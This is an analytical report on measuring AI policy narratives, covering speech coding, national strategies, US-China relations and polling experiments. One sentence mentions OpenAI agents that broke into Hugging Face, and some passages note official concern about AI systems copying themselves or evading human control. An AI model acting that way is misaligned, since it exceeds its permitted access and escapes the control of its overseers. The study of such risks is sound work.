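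They first searched about 1.5 million speeches using a dictionary of terms for AI, automation and related technologies, translated into the parliaments' languages, which produced 19,411 candidates. They kept the search broad because they could discard false hits later but could not recover speeches it missed. They then used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to classify each candidate, in its original language, by whether it connected AI or automation with work. This left 5,317 speeches, of which 3,076 made the connection directly.

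Gemini also coded each speech's diagnosis (threat or opportunity) and response, without information about the speaker's party family or whether the party was in government. Each speech could receive a main and a secondary code, so it could be coded as both threat and opportunity. The response categories were broad. Regulation included limits on surveillance at work, enablement and investment included public money for AI infrastructure, and compensation ranged from unemployment insurance to a basic income.

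Chueri and Törnberg checked Gemini's codes against 728 assigned by people. On the main sample of 538 speeches, Gemini agreed with the lead human coder on relevance 97.8 per cent of the time, with precision of 96.9 per cent and recall of 95.7 per cent. Its F1 was 0.89 for diagnoses and 0.88 for responses. A second person coded 190 speeches chosen for their difficulty. On these, agreement on relevance fell to 85.8 per cent, and Cohen's kappa, which like alpha corrects for chance, fell from 0.95 to 0.68.

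These results are good for a collection in so many languages, but the recall figure covers only Gemini's step, so the dictionary may have missed speeches that nobody checked. The F1 scores also leave out errors from the previous step, because they cover only speeches that both Gemini and the human coder considered relevant.

To compare party families, Chueri and Törnberg grouped the speeches by party, country and year. Suppose that a party made n speeches with a clear diagnosis in one year, and y of them described a threat. The model treats y as the result of n draws, each with the same probability p of describing a threat, and estimates p from:

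log(p / (1 − p)) = constant + year + party family + country + party

The left side is the logarithm of the odds, which keeps every predicted share between 0 and 100 per cent. The model estimates a separate effect for each year and each party family. The country and party terms allow for some countries and parties discussing AI more gloomily than others. These terms are random intercepts, so the model pulls estimates based on only a few speeches towards the average, and an unusual party with three speeches has little influence on the result for its family. Separate models of the same form cover opportunity and each response.

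The families gave fairly similar amounts of attention to the topic of AI and work but diagnosed it very differently. The table shows shares of speeches with a clear diagnosis. The threat and opportunity shares can add up to more than 100 per cent because many speeches mention both.

| Party family | Threat | Opportunity | Main response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radical left | About 90% | Under a third | Regulation |
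| Green | More common than opportunity | Less common than threat | Regulation and enablement about equally |
| Social democratic | About as common as opportunity | About as common as threat | Enablement |
| Liberal, conservative and Christian democratic | About a third | 80–86% | Enablement |
| Radical right | About a third, slightly above the mainstream right | 80–86% | Enablement |

Ninety per cent of speeches from the radical left describe a threat, compared with one-third of speeches from the right. These shares correspond to odds of 9 to 1 and 1 to 2, which differ by a factor of about 18. More surprisingly, radical-right parties do not present AI as a threat to workers much more often than other parties of the right, even though earlier research found that workers whose jobs are exposed to automation are more likely to vote for them.

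Across all party families, enablement and investment made up 55.2 per cent of the responses, regulation 21.8 per cent, training 20.6 per cent and compensation 2.3 per cent. Speeches that diagnosed a threat usually called for regulation, while those that diagnosed an opportunity overwhelmingly called for enablement. Social democrats' speeches split the same way, with one group about threats and regulation and another about opportunities and investment. The coding may have exaggerated this link if Gemini used a speaker's diagnosis to interpret unclear proposals.

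In a separate model, Chueri and Törnberg compared governing parties with opposition parties, controlling for party family, country and year. Governing parties were somewhat more likely to describe AI as an opportunity and favour enablement, while opposition parties tended more towards describing it as a threat and favouring regulation. This difference was smaller than the one between party families. Ministers have national strategies to defend and public services to modernise, which may encourage optimism, but Chueri and Törnberg do not claim that taking office changes what a party says.

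The study also tracks counts over time, which is rare. Candidate AI speeches rose from 1.06 per cent of all speeches in 2023 to 1.70 per cent in early 2026, and the share of them that concerned work rose from 18.0 to 33.8 per cent. Together, these shares imply that candidate AI speeches about work roughly tripled, from about 0.19 to 0.57 per cent of all speeches.

None of this measures the safety story, because the second step would have removed a speech about human extinction that did not mention work. The race story is present, but it appears under both "threat" and "opportunity" in Chueri and Törnberg's diagnoses. In an exploratory topic analysis, 14.8 per cent of the threat material concerned falling behind in the AI economy, and 37.8 per cent of the opportunity material concerned competitiveness and innovation. A speaker who warned that a rival was pulling ahead could therefore appear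 under "threat" while wanting faster adoption. "Regulation" also needs careful interpretation, because its largest topic was the protection of copyright, creative work and the media.

If the codes are sound, counts like these can show how common an argument is and which parties make it, but not what it achieved. Chueri and Törnberg point out that enacted policy also depends on coalition bargaining, courts, officials and organised interests, and that their models show only associations.

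Members' statements at a hearing can also run counter to what Congress is about to do. In June 2025, Transformer reported lawmakers' questions about losing control of superintelligence and noted in the same issue that Congress seemed poised to stop states from regulating AI for a decade.

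## What national strategies and summits show

A national AI strategy suits the coding scheme because it has an opening, a list of measures and a date. A researcher can code the narrative in the opening, then check which measures follow. But a ministry may have chosen the measures first and written the opening afterwards.

### How five plans begin

The table applies the scheme to the US AI Action Plan, the UK's AI Opportunities Action Plan, the European Commission's AI Continent Action Plan and two Chinese plans.

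| Plan | Opening story | Hero | Rival | Main measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, July 2025 | Race | American companies and workers | China, often just "adversaries" or "competitors" | Fewer rules, faster permits for data centres, government purchasing, exports of American AI |
| UK, January 2025 | Opportunity | Government and British start-ups | None; the danger is dependence on other countries' AI | More public computing power, zones for data centres, AI in public services |
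| EU, April 2025 | Opportunity, with some race language | European researchers and industry | None cast as a villain | Large computing centres, data, skills, easier compliance with the EU's AI Act |
| China, 2017 (New Generation AI Development Plan) | Opportunity and race together | The state and Chinese companies | "Major developed countries" | Research funding, industrial policy, standards, targets up to 2030 |
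| China, 2025 (AI+ Initiative) | Opportunity | The state, and industries that adopt AI | None | Use of AI across the economy |

Only the American plan opens with a race story and no other narrative. Its first line puts the country "in a race to achieve global dominance", according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. A second coder might dispute how some of the other rows are coded, because a plan that mostly lists benefits may lack the obstacle that an opportunity story needs. The AI+ Initiative counts as an opportunity story only if the coder accepts China's economic and demographic problems as the obstacle.

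The four governments' measures vary less than the narratives that introduce them. All four want more computing capacity or wider use of AI, so the choice of narrative can't explain that part of their policy. The plans differ more on regulation and exports, but even these differences match the narratives only loosely. The EU had already adopted its AI Act when it published its 2025 plan, which opens with an opportunity narrative. That November, the Commission also proposed loosening the rules by delaying some of the act's obligations.

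Changes within one country are more informative, because its laws and institutions stay roughly the same. In Transformer's account, the Biden administration used the race with China to justify limits on exports of advanced chips, partly because some officials believed that the first country to build AGI would gain lasting dominance. The Trump administration kept the race narrative but drew a different conclusion. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said winning meant that "the world runs on the American technology stack", which is a reason to sell American chips and software abroad.

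The two administrations had different ideas of what winning the AI race meant. A government racing to reach AGI has reason to deny its rival chips, while one competing for market share has reason to sell them. A codebook should therefore record what the race is supposed to be for. Policy also changed less than the speeches suggest. Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, point out that chip controls began under Trump in 2020, that Biden's Commerce Department expanded them four times, and that Trump's second administration signalled it would simplify rather than abolish them.

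### Summits and institutes that changed their names

Summit names are a much quicker indicator. Britain held the first global AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 and called it the AI Safety Summit. It was followed by the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025 and the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. In Paris, Vice President Vance said the AI future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety".

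Four summits, each named by a different host, are weak evidence of the steady retreat from the safety story that their names suggest. India might have chosen "Impact" even if it had hosted in 2023. The name is also a poor guide to what a summit produced. Leading developers, including the Chinese company Zhipu AI, signed safety pledges at the Seoul meeting, which had no "safety" in its title. Siddiqui and colleagues note that China's government signed the Bletchley declaration but not the intergovernmental statement at Seoul.

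The national institutes make a better comparison, because each kept the same parent government department through the change. In February 2025 the UK's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute. Ministers said it would not work on bias or freedom of speech and would concentrate on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks and crime, with a new team on criminal misuse. Under the coding table, the institute dropped one kind of societal harm (discrimination) and took on more of another (fraud and child abuse). It also kept the core of the safety story, though a coder who looked only at the name would have recorded that it dropped it.

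In June 2025 the US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The Commerce Department kept its work on testing models for cyber, biological and chemical risks, but told it also to assess rival countries' AI systems and to resist foreign rules that burden American companies. These additions moved its duties towards the race narrative. Both institutes depended on companies' voluntary cooperation before and after the change, so neither lost any legal powers.

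Researchers should record funding and staffing separately. After its renaming, the British institute advertised funding of about £66 million a year, which doesn't suggest that ministers were winding it down. The American institute was always much smaller, and Congress set aside up to $10 million for it in 2024. Its first director left in February 2025, after the change of president and four months before the institute was renamed. A before-and-after comparison that started in June would miss that departure.

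### Does China tell the race story?

American politicians usually assume that China is in an AI race with the United States. Researchers can test part of this assumption by coding Chinese documents with the same rules they use for American ones.

Lambach, Landwehr-Matlé and Oppermann (2023), in *Narratives of "Tech Wars"*, built a codebook for American, Chinese and EU strategies. It covers three elements of a story:

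- **Setting:** whether the text presents world politics as confrontational, competitive or cooperative, and whether it treats AI as an opportunity or a danger, and as an economic or a security matter.
- **Protagonists:** which motives and policies the text attributes to the other two powers.
- **Plot:** what the government wants from AI, and which domestic and international measures it proposes.

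All three researchers read three texts, one from each power, revised the codes, and then did the same with three more. So far they have reported results only for China, based on 15 documents. All three settings appeared in these documents, but economic competition dominated, and AI was presented far more often as an opportunity than as a threat. The documents almost never named the United States or the EU as characters, referring instead to "major developed countries" or to states that should not seek "absolute military advantage".

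The Chinese texts are still ambitious. In the 2017 plan, China's State Council called AI "a new focus of international competition" and aimed to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. A 2018 paper on technical standards discussed ensuring that Chinese industry would "seize the lead". The coding table counts such passages as race stories if they treat relative speed as decisive, even though they name no rival. Lambach and colleagues nonetheless call the "AI arms race" a misnomer, because governments had not made AI wholly a security matter. Their results are preliminary, they report no measure of agreement between coders, and their documents stop in 2023.

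Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, makes the narrower claim that the race between the two countries to a decisive advantage through superintelligence is a "dangerous fiction", created mostly in the United States. He considers it dangerous because it could come true. If each government believes the other is racing, each has a reason to start. One of his co-authors sets out the case in Transformer, drawing on their joint research.

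Some of the evidence concerns who first told the story of an AI race. The article cites a *New Yorker* report that Altman warned American intelligence officers in 2017 of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars of public money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was "just being used as a sales pitch".

China's AI+ Initiative does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The March 2026 five-year plan does, but only as something for which China will "explore development paths". The Chinese term for AGI also translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which suggests wide use more than a fixed end point. The government has not gathered the country's computing power in one place either, as a state project to build AGI would probably require. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the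 Triple Risk of an AI Race*, reach a similar but more guarded judgement, that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence".

There is also evidence that the race narrative comes partly from China. American alarm about China's AI began after China's 2017 plan, so Chinese officials contributed to it. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said that they want to build AGI. Asia Times (2026) reports that in July 2026 Chinese state media and commentators said Washington had asked for talks because it feared that Beijing was gaining the upper hand in the global AI race.

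The evidence from China's behaviour is also ambiguous. Chinese companies spend far less than American ones on the largest models, but US export controls limit the chips they can buy, so low spending may reflect those limits rather than a lack of ambition. A government would also leave a secret programme out of its five-year plan. The article's funding is relevant too. Transformer discloses that its main funder, a foundation concerned with catastrophic risks, also funded two of the research groups that shaped Biden's chip policy. This complicates the account in which companies persuaded Washington that it was in a race, because people worried about AI's dangers helped to spread that idea.

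The disagreement over whether the race is mutual shrinks when researchers code the prize separately. The US and Chinese governments both describe a contest for economic and technological leadership, and both set out to win it. The race to superintelligence appears much more often in American texts. In 2024, for example, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach AGI. The race will therefore look mutual in a study that labels both contests "race" and mostly American in one that counts only the race to superintelligence.

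### Shared worries in 44 documents

Siddiqui and colleagues looked for common ground between two competing governments in 30 Chinese and 14 American documents, which they gathered in April 2024 and read in the original languages. They marked 430 passages by risk and by method of governance, then graded the overlap as "strong" if most or all of the material agreed, "moderate" if there was some agreement with clear differences, and "weak" if most of it differed.

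| Risk | Overlap |
|---|---|
| Too little transparency for users; unreliable systems | Strong |
| Bias; systems that fail in unfamiliar conditions; systems that nobody can explain; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | Moderate |
| Loss of privacy | Weak |

American and Chinese documents agree most on transparency and reliability, which fall outside the safety narrative because an opaque or unreliable product rarely threatens a catastrophe. The shared topic closest to that narrative is "dangerous capabilities", but the two countries often meant different things by it. In American documents, the question was whether AI would make it easier to build a biological weapon than it already was. A Chinese state-linked institute tested models for information about hazardous chemicals, but classified the test under illegal content, together with gambling and pornography. A 2024 draft of a Chinese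 safety standard mentioned chemical and biological weapons, but a later draft left them out. Siddiqui and colleagues found some concern in the Chinese texts about AI systems that copy themselves or evade human control, and much more in the American texts.

The method has two weaknesses. Two of the researchers graded each overlap independently and then settled their differences, but the researchers did not calculate agreement between coders. More seriously, nine documents from the US executive branch supplied 161 of the 189 American passages, and much of the analysis relies on one of them, Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Trump revoked in January 2025. The American half of the comparison therefore largely reflects the previous administration's concerns.

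China's position has also changed. In September 2024 the committee responsible for the draft standard published a safety framework that listed AI escaping human control among future risks. Repeating the study with documents from 2025 and 2026 might show the old pattern reversed, with loss of control more prominent in official Chinese texts than in American ones.

### Did anyone listen to the public comments?

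Governments often ask for written comments before they finish a strategy or a rule. Unlike speeches, these consultations let researchers compare what each group requested with what ended up in the final document. The measure is called uptake. In its simplest version, the researcher codes the stories and requests in each submission, codes the final document by the same rules, and calculates what share of each group's requests appears in it.

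The raw share can mislead badly because it can count requests for things the government already planned to do. Suppose companies make 40 different requests and the final strategy contains 24 of them, while citizens make 50 and it contains 10. Uptake is 60 per cent for companies and 20 per cent for citizens. But the government had announced 20 of the companies' 24 successful requests, and five of the citizens' 10, before the consultation opened. Among the new requests, it took up four of the companies' 20 (20 per cent) and five of the citizens' 45 (11 per cent), so the gap falls from 40 percentage points to nine.

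The White House asked for comments on its AI Action Plan in February 2025 and received more than 10,000. OpenAI's submission mentions China more than 30 times and invokes it in every policy proposal, according to Transformer. The company used the race with China to argue for faster data centre construction, more government use of AI, and fewer copyright restrictions on training data. The final plan includes the first two but does not mention copyright.

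The plan appears to have taken up two of OpenAI's three requests, and it shares a narrative with OpenAI's submission. But in January 2025, before the consultation, Trump had ordered officials to write the plan and had given its purpose as sustaining America's "global AI dominance". OpenAI may have repeated the president's narrative to the administration. It may also have helped to shape that narrative earlier, in private meetings or through its own publicity, which a comparison of submissions with the final text can't detect. The outcome of the copyright request is more useful evidence, because it shows that invoking China in support of a proposal was not enough to get it into the plan.

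In *Lost in Translation*, Aaronson and Moreno (2025) compared three earlier consultations. The American one, in 2024, was about AI models whose weights anyone can download.

| Country | Subject | Submissions | Largest group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Responsible AI | 510, of which 447 public | Individuals, 36% of the public ones |
| United States | Open model weights | 326 | Individuals, 74% |
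| Colombia | Ethical and sustainable adoption of AI | 73 | Academics, 57.5% |

They asked how each government sought comments, what background it gave, whom it tried to reach, who replied, and whether officials showed that they had used the replies. They concluded that policymakers in all three countries were not really listening. In each country, fewer than one per cent of people responded, and the government did not advertise its consultations widely or explain what it did with the answers.

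The evidence for poor outreach is much stronger than the evidence for low uptake. Aaronson and Moreno sorted the respondents into groups, but their five questions did not involve comparing each request with the final policy. A government can follow a comment without acknowledging it, as may have happened in the United States. Many anonymous commenters there argued strongly for open models, and in July 2024 the agency that ran the consultation advised against restricting such models for the time being. A researcher who coded requests and outcomes would record a match, but companies and academics had asked for the same thing. The one-per-cent standard is also of little use because hardly any written consultation would meet it.

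Coding thousands of submissions by hand takes a lot of labor. A rubric that Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026) present in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* might reduce it. The rubric scores policy texts on five goals: safety and security, national security, civil and human rights, antitrust, and industrial policy. Scoring both the submissions and the final document could show whose priorities the government's most resembled. Carvão, Adler and colleagues caution that general-purpose language models give different scores depending on the model and the prompt. The scores also measure only how much a text emphasizes each goal, so a researcher studying uptake would still have to code each narrative's moral.

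### The US-China talks of 2026

The race story does not always make governments refuse cooperation. In the autumn of 2026, the United States and China announced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about serious incidents, in the same month that Trump was proclaiming "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" (quoted by Rendall and colleagues).

The two governments described the agreement differently. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. *Urgent* (Xinhua, 2026), the Chinese state news agency's report of the same agreement, calls the technology "artificial intelligence" throughout. A researcher who coded only the American fact sheet would record that China had adopted the language of superintelligence,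 a change that matters a good deal for Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument but that the Chinese text does not support.

In November the leaders met again, at a summit of Asia-Pacific economies in Shenzhen. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump rejected global regulation of AI while Xi Jinping called for cooperation on safety. But according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that the two had agreed that humans should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI. In the same interview, he said that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Under the "every story" rule, a coder might record both race and safety, with the two morals that America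 should stay ahead and that humans should stay in charge.

The dates don't fit well with the explanation that public alarm about AI in September pushed the governments towards safety. The leaders had already agreed in May to hold an intergovernmental dialogue, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), so the September warnings cannot have started the process, though they may have influenced the incident channel. Under Biden, the two countries had already held AI talks in Geneva and agreed to keep AI from controlling decisions on nuclear weapons, while the United States was tightening its chip controls.

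Another explanation is that governments give up little by promising to talk, and that the race narrative governs their more consequential decisions. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese customers rent. Those restrictions bind companies, but in September it was unclear which incidents would justify using the new channel. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, writes that neither government has explained how the military understanding will work. A dataset that recorded only whether the countries "cooperated" would give the dialogue and the chip rules equal weight.

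The cost explanation fits these events, but it was easy to construct afterwards. China's part in the talks calls for as much suspicion as America's. Xi's appeal for cooperation can serve China's competitive interests, since the country wants access to foreign chips. In the documents that Lambach and colleagues coded, Beijing opposed "exclusive groups" in technology as US trade restrictions grew.

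A fairer test would set the criteria before Trump and Xi meet again, which they are due to do at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December 2026. A researcher could list the results that would count as cooperation requiring concessions, such as a published list of incidents that each side must report, a procedure for checking the military promise, or a chip restriction that Washington relaxes in return for a Chinese safety commitment. If the race narrative determines whether governments make such concessions, none of these results should appear while both governments keep repeating it.

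## Testing whether stories move legislators and the public

Experiments and time-series studies give better evidence than counts of stories about whether a story changes what people do. In an experiment, researchers choose at random who receives a story, so the people who receive it and those who don't are otherwise alike on average. If the two groups then behave differently, either the story or chance caused the difference, and researchers can calculate how often chance alone would produce one that large. In a time-series study, researchers track several groups over months or years to see whose attention shifts first. Because the researchers don't decide at random who receives a story, some outside event may have shifted every group's attention.

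### Emails to 7,300 legislative offices

*Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting*, by the political scientists Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, reports the main experiment on legislators and AI. In late 2021, they worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices, inviting legislators to a webinar on AI policy. They registered their analysis plan beforehand, which makes it harder to select favorable results later.

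Each office received one of six emails, chosen at random. The emails combined three kinds of content with two frames.

| Content | Competition frame | Ethics frame |
|---|---|---|
| Narrative | Growing competition between the US and China | Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition |
| Expert information | Facts about economic and geopolitical effects | Facts about social and ethical effects |
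| Control | Background on the think tank | Background on the think tank |

Schiff and Schiff counted an office as engaged if someone clicked a link to further material, registered for the webinar or attended it. Engagement was 34 per cent higher with narratives than with the control emails, and 28 per cent higher with expert information. The two frames did equally well. In their article for the London School of Economics, they add that this was true regardless of party.

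These are relative increases. If 10 per cent of the control offices had engaged, a 34 per cent rise would bring engagement to 13.4 per cent among offices sent a narrative, and a 28 per cent rise would bring it to 12.8 per cent among those sent expert information. With about 2,430 offices per type of content, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference would run from about −1.3 to +2.5 percentage points. So the results give no reason to rank stories above facts, and Schiff and Schiff conclude only that stories work as well.

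It is less clear that the narrative itself caused the effect. The control email linked to the think tank's website, while the others linked to a story or a fact sheet about AI. Legislators may prefer an email about a policy problem to one about an organisation, which would explain why stories and fact sheets both outperformed the control by similar amounts.

In the coding table's terms, the experiment compared a race story with a story of societal harm. None of the emails warned of a catastrophe, so the experiment did not test the safety story. Equal interest in the two frames also does not imply equal effects on policy. One legislator might oppose a facial recognition rule after reading about China, and another might sponsor it after reading about Williams, but each would count as one engaged office. The clicks may also have come from aides rather than legislators.

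The date of the experiment also matters, because Schiff and Schiff sent the emails a year before the release of ChatGPT. Legislators engaged more in states that had not yet passed AI laws, and few legislators are likely to be so new to the subject now. Party differences may also have grown, so a Republican who opened an email about facial recognition in 2021 might delete it today. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026), in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, surveyed 129 state legislators in 44 states and studied debates in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois to find out what could turn a seemingly bipartisan issue into a partisan one.

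### Congress and the public on Twitter

Schiff's time-series study, the source of the frame counts discussed earlier, tests whether members of Congress follow the public's attention to AI. It compares the two groups' Twitter messages week by week over three years.

Two series that both grow for three years will look related even if neither affects the other. Schiff deals with this by using an ARIMA model, short for autoregressive integrated moving average. "Autoregressive" means that the model can predict this week's value from earlier weeks' values. "Integrated" means that it works with changes from week to week, which removes a steady trend. "Moving average" means that an unexplained jump last week can carry over into this one. For the public's influence on Congress, Schiff used a simple version, which leaves out the autoregressive part:

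C(t) = β × P(t) + e(t)

e(t) = e(t−1) + u(t) + θ × u(t−1)

Here C(t) is the number of congressional messages in week t, P(t) is the number of public messages in the same week, and u(t) is the unpredictable remainder. The coefficient of interest, β, measures how congressional messages move with public ones after accounting for Congress's own momentum.

The table shows the results for a one-standard-deviation rise, a typical-sized swing, in public messages. The p-value is the probability of getting an estimate at least this far from zero if there were no true relationship.

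| Messages | Congress's weekly average | Extra congressional messages | Change | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All AI | 6.66 | 1.49 | +22.4% | 0.003 |
| Innovation frame | 2.28 | 0.46 | +20.2% | 0.015 |
| Ethics frame | 1.98 | 0.26 | +13.1% | 0.149 |
| Competition frame | 0.81 | 0.03 | +3.7% | 0.733 |

Schiff concludes that the public influences Congress on AI in general and on innovation, but has little role in the competition frame. That last conclusion rests on very little data, since the 535 members of Congress together sent fewer than one competition message a week. The 95 per cent interval for the competition estimate, calculated from the p-value, runs from a fall of roughly 18 per cent to a rise of roughly 25 per cent, so the public's influence on competition messages could have been nil, or as strong as its influence on AI messages overall.

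The estimates for innovation and ethics also give no evidence of a real difference between the two. One passes the usual 5 per cent threshold and the other doesn't, but they differ by only 0.20 messages a week, with a standard error of about 0.26 if they are independent. The percentages are also doubtful, because Congress's 1,477 messages over three years come to about 9.4 a week, well above the listed average of 6.66. With 9.4 as the baseline, the overall rise would be about 16 per cent.

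Public and congressional messages in the same week could also have influenced each other. Schiff therefore ran a second analysis, a vector autoregression, which includes the public, Congress and *The New York Times* together. It predicts each group's attention from all three groups' attention in the previous two weeks:

C(t) = constant + [C, P and N one week earlier] + [C, P and N two weeks earlier] + u(t)

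N is the number of newspaper articles, and each term in brackets has its own weight. Similar equations predict P and N. The researcher then simulates a jump in one group's attention and calculates how the others respond over the following weeks. After a jump in public attention, the number of congressional messages rose, both overall and in the innovation frame. A jump in congressional attention had no such effect on the public. Public attention explained 9 to 10 per cent of the variation in congressional attention.

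Even if the public's messages come before legislators' messages, that is weak evidence that the public influenced legislators. If a committee announces a hearing two weeks ahead, the public may post about it at once and legislators only on the day. The model would then show the public's posts leading to the legislators' posts, even though the hearing prompted both. Schiff acknowledges that the models leave out elections and dramatic events. The "public" here also includes only people who used the hashtag #AI, many of whom presumably worked with the technology or promoted it.

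Trends in the data suggest another source for the race story. The share of Congress's AI messages about competition rose from almost zero in 2017 to about a quarter in 2019, and Schiff suspects that members were listening to military and geopolitical experts. *Setting the Agenda for AI* (Schiff, 2022), the dissertation behind both studies, also describes the early AI agenda as driven mainly by experts. *How Do State Lawmakers Decide What to Prioritize?* (2025), from New York University's research centre CSMaP, reports that state legislators respond to both constituents and national politicians, but most of all to politically engaged partisans in their own states. A repeat with current data would therefore need to separate voters by how engaged they are.

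### Whether the race story lowers support for rules

If voters want fewer rules after hearing that China might win the AI race, legislators have a reason to tell that story whether or not they believe it. Yet nobody appears to have published the obvious experiment, in which some people read a race story, others do not, and both groups say how much regulation they want.

The closest experiment appears in *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, a chapter of a 2019 report by Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe. They told all the American respondents that analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning. Some then read a short article in which a national security official called for heavy investment to stay ahead of China. Others read a warning from Elon Musk that the race could lead to a catastrophic war, or a similar warning from Stephen Hawking that also appealed to common humanity.

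The official's article hardly changed anyone's views. Musk's warning reduced agreement with more spending on military AI by 27 per cent. But even the control group had read that a race was under way, so the experiment could not measure the effect of that idea. The questions were also about military spending and cooperation with China, not rules for developers. The most useful result may be that answers on spending and cooperation were almost unrelated (a correlation of −0.05), and many people saw no conflict between competing with China and cooperating with it.

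Recent polls show the same pattern for regulation. In RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), 72 per cent of respondents rated the importance of American leadership in AI at 6 or more out of 10. Gallup found that 79 per cent thought it important for the US to have more advanced AI than other countries, while 88 per cent of Democrats and 79 per cent of Republicans wanted to maintain rules for safety and data security. Republicans and Democrats differ more over the race itself. Pew Research Center (2026) reports that 54 per cent of Republicans and 34 per cent of Democrats call being the AI leader important.

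Some pollsters ask voters to weigh strict AI rules against innovation or competition with China. Change Research's *How Voters View AI Safety and Innovation* reports that in March 2025, 62 per cent of voters preferred strict rules even if they slowed innovation, while 20 per cent preferred fewer rules. Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, describes the same firm's April 2026 poll of 2,702 voters, in which a majority wanted stricter rules even if China might take the lead. By contrast, America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling project, concludes from its own survey that the threat of a Chinese lead "can soften support for restrictions".

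Both could be right. Suppose 75 per cent of voters want strict rules when nobody mentions China, and 55 per cent do when the question mentions it. The race story would have reduced support for regulation by 20 points, but a majority would still be in favour. To measure the effect, a pollster has to mention China to only a random half of the sample. Detecting a fall from 62 to 57 per cent would take about 3,000 people, slightly more than Change Research polled in April.

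AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) found that between 59 and 78 per cent of 1,007 likely voters favoured federal oversight, depending on which of eight wordings was used. The wordings described different policies, so the range reflects the appeal of the policies as well as the effect of the words. A pair of questions about a local ban on data centres is more revealing. Support was 57 per cent when the alternative was data centres without AI rules, and 38 per cent when the alternative came with safeguards. The same poll found that more Republicans than Democrats supported export controls (72 against 61 per cent) and national-security testing of the most capable models (65 against 56 per cent). A race story may therefore raise support for some rules while lowering it for others, and an experiment that asks about "regulation" in general could miss both effects.

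### Promises and warnings

Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) tested the opportunity story more directly in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*. They showed 2,142 Americans either positive or negative messages about AI's effects on the environment. The positive messages lowered support for regulation and raised support for subsidies.

In a larger experiment about jobs, *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024. Participants read one of three versions of a statement by an invented politician, except for a control group, which read nothing. In the optimistic version, the politician predicted higher productivity and new jobs, and promised to promote AI. In the pessimistic version, the politician predicted fewer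 and worse jobs, and promised to protect workers. The balanced version combined the two.

| Statement | Politicians should intervene | Willing to sign a petition about AI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 45% |
| Optimistic | −2.6 points | −3.0 points |
| Balanced | +4.0 points | −3.5 points |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 points | No significant change |

The warning changed opinion more than the optimistic statement did, but it did not make people more willing to act. Its effect on support for specific policies was hard to interpret because support for regulation rose slightly after all three statements, including the optimistic one. Each statement also combined a plot with a moral, so the design can't separate the effect of the predicted job losses from that of the politician's promise.

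About 43 per cent of all respondents said they would sign one of the petitions, but only about 3 per cent did. When Battiston and colleagues questioned 2,991 of the same people about two months later, the groups no longer differed in their demand for intervention (p = 0.80). If the four groups were about equal in size, the second survey had roughly a three-in-four chance of detecting the pessimistic statement's full effect, but only about a one-in-four chance of detecting an effect half that size, so some effect may have survived. Still, a story a legislator hears in the spring is unlikely to decide an autumn vote unless someone keeps repeating it.

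In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) showed 1,063 Americans sets of four warnings about AI, drawn from a list of 18, and asked which would make them most and least likely to act. Messages about jobs and children ranked highest, and those about human extinction ranked lowest. Trippenbach and colleagues infer that extinction is an ineffective theme for the public. But their method only compares messages with one another, so even the lowest-ranked could be more effective than no message. Each theme also had only three messages, and a single unpopular one lowered the score for mental health.

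Events may have changed the ranking since then. In July and August 2026, Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recorded focus groups' moment-by-moment reactions to messages about AI. The firm recommends a story that starts with jobs, children and privacy, then covers the OpenAI agents that had just broken into the AI platform Hugging Face, and only then raises catastrophe. Under the "every story" rule, a coder would record both societal harm and safety. The focus groups had no control group, so the results can suggest this story but cannot show that it works.

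### Whether catastrophe warnings distract from present harms

Some critics object that the safety story diverts attention from harms that AI is already causing. *AI and the falling sky*, a journal article, argues that headlines about existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparable disaster) do this. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the argument into two claims, first that talk of extinction has effects such as more hype and investment or more prominence for technology executives, and second that these effects draw attention away from present harms. The paper questions the first claim because the success of ChatGPT could explain both the investment and the fear. It concedes that some distraction is possible if people speak only of distant, abstract systems and play down current harms.

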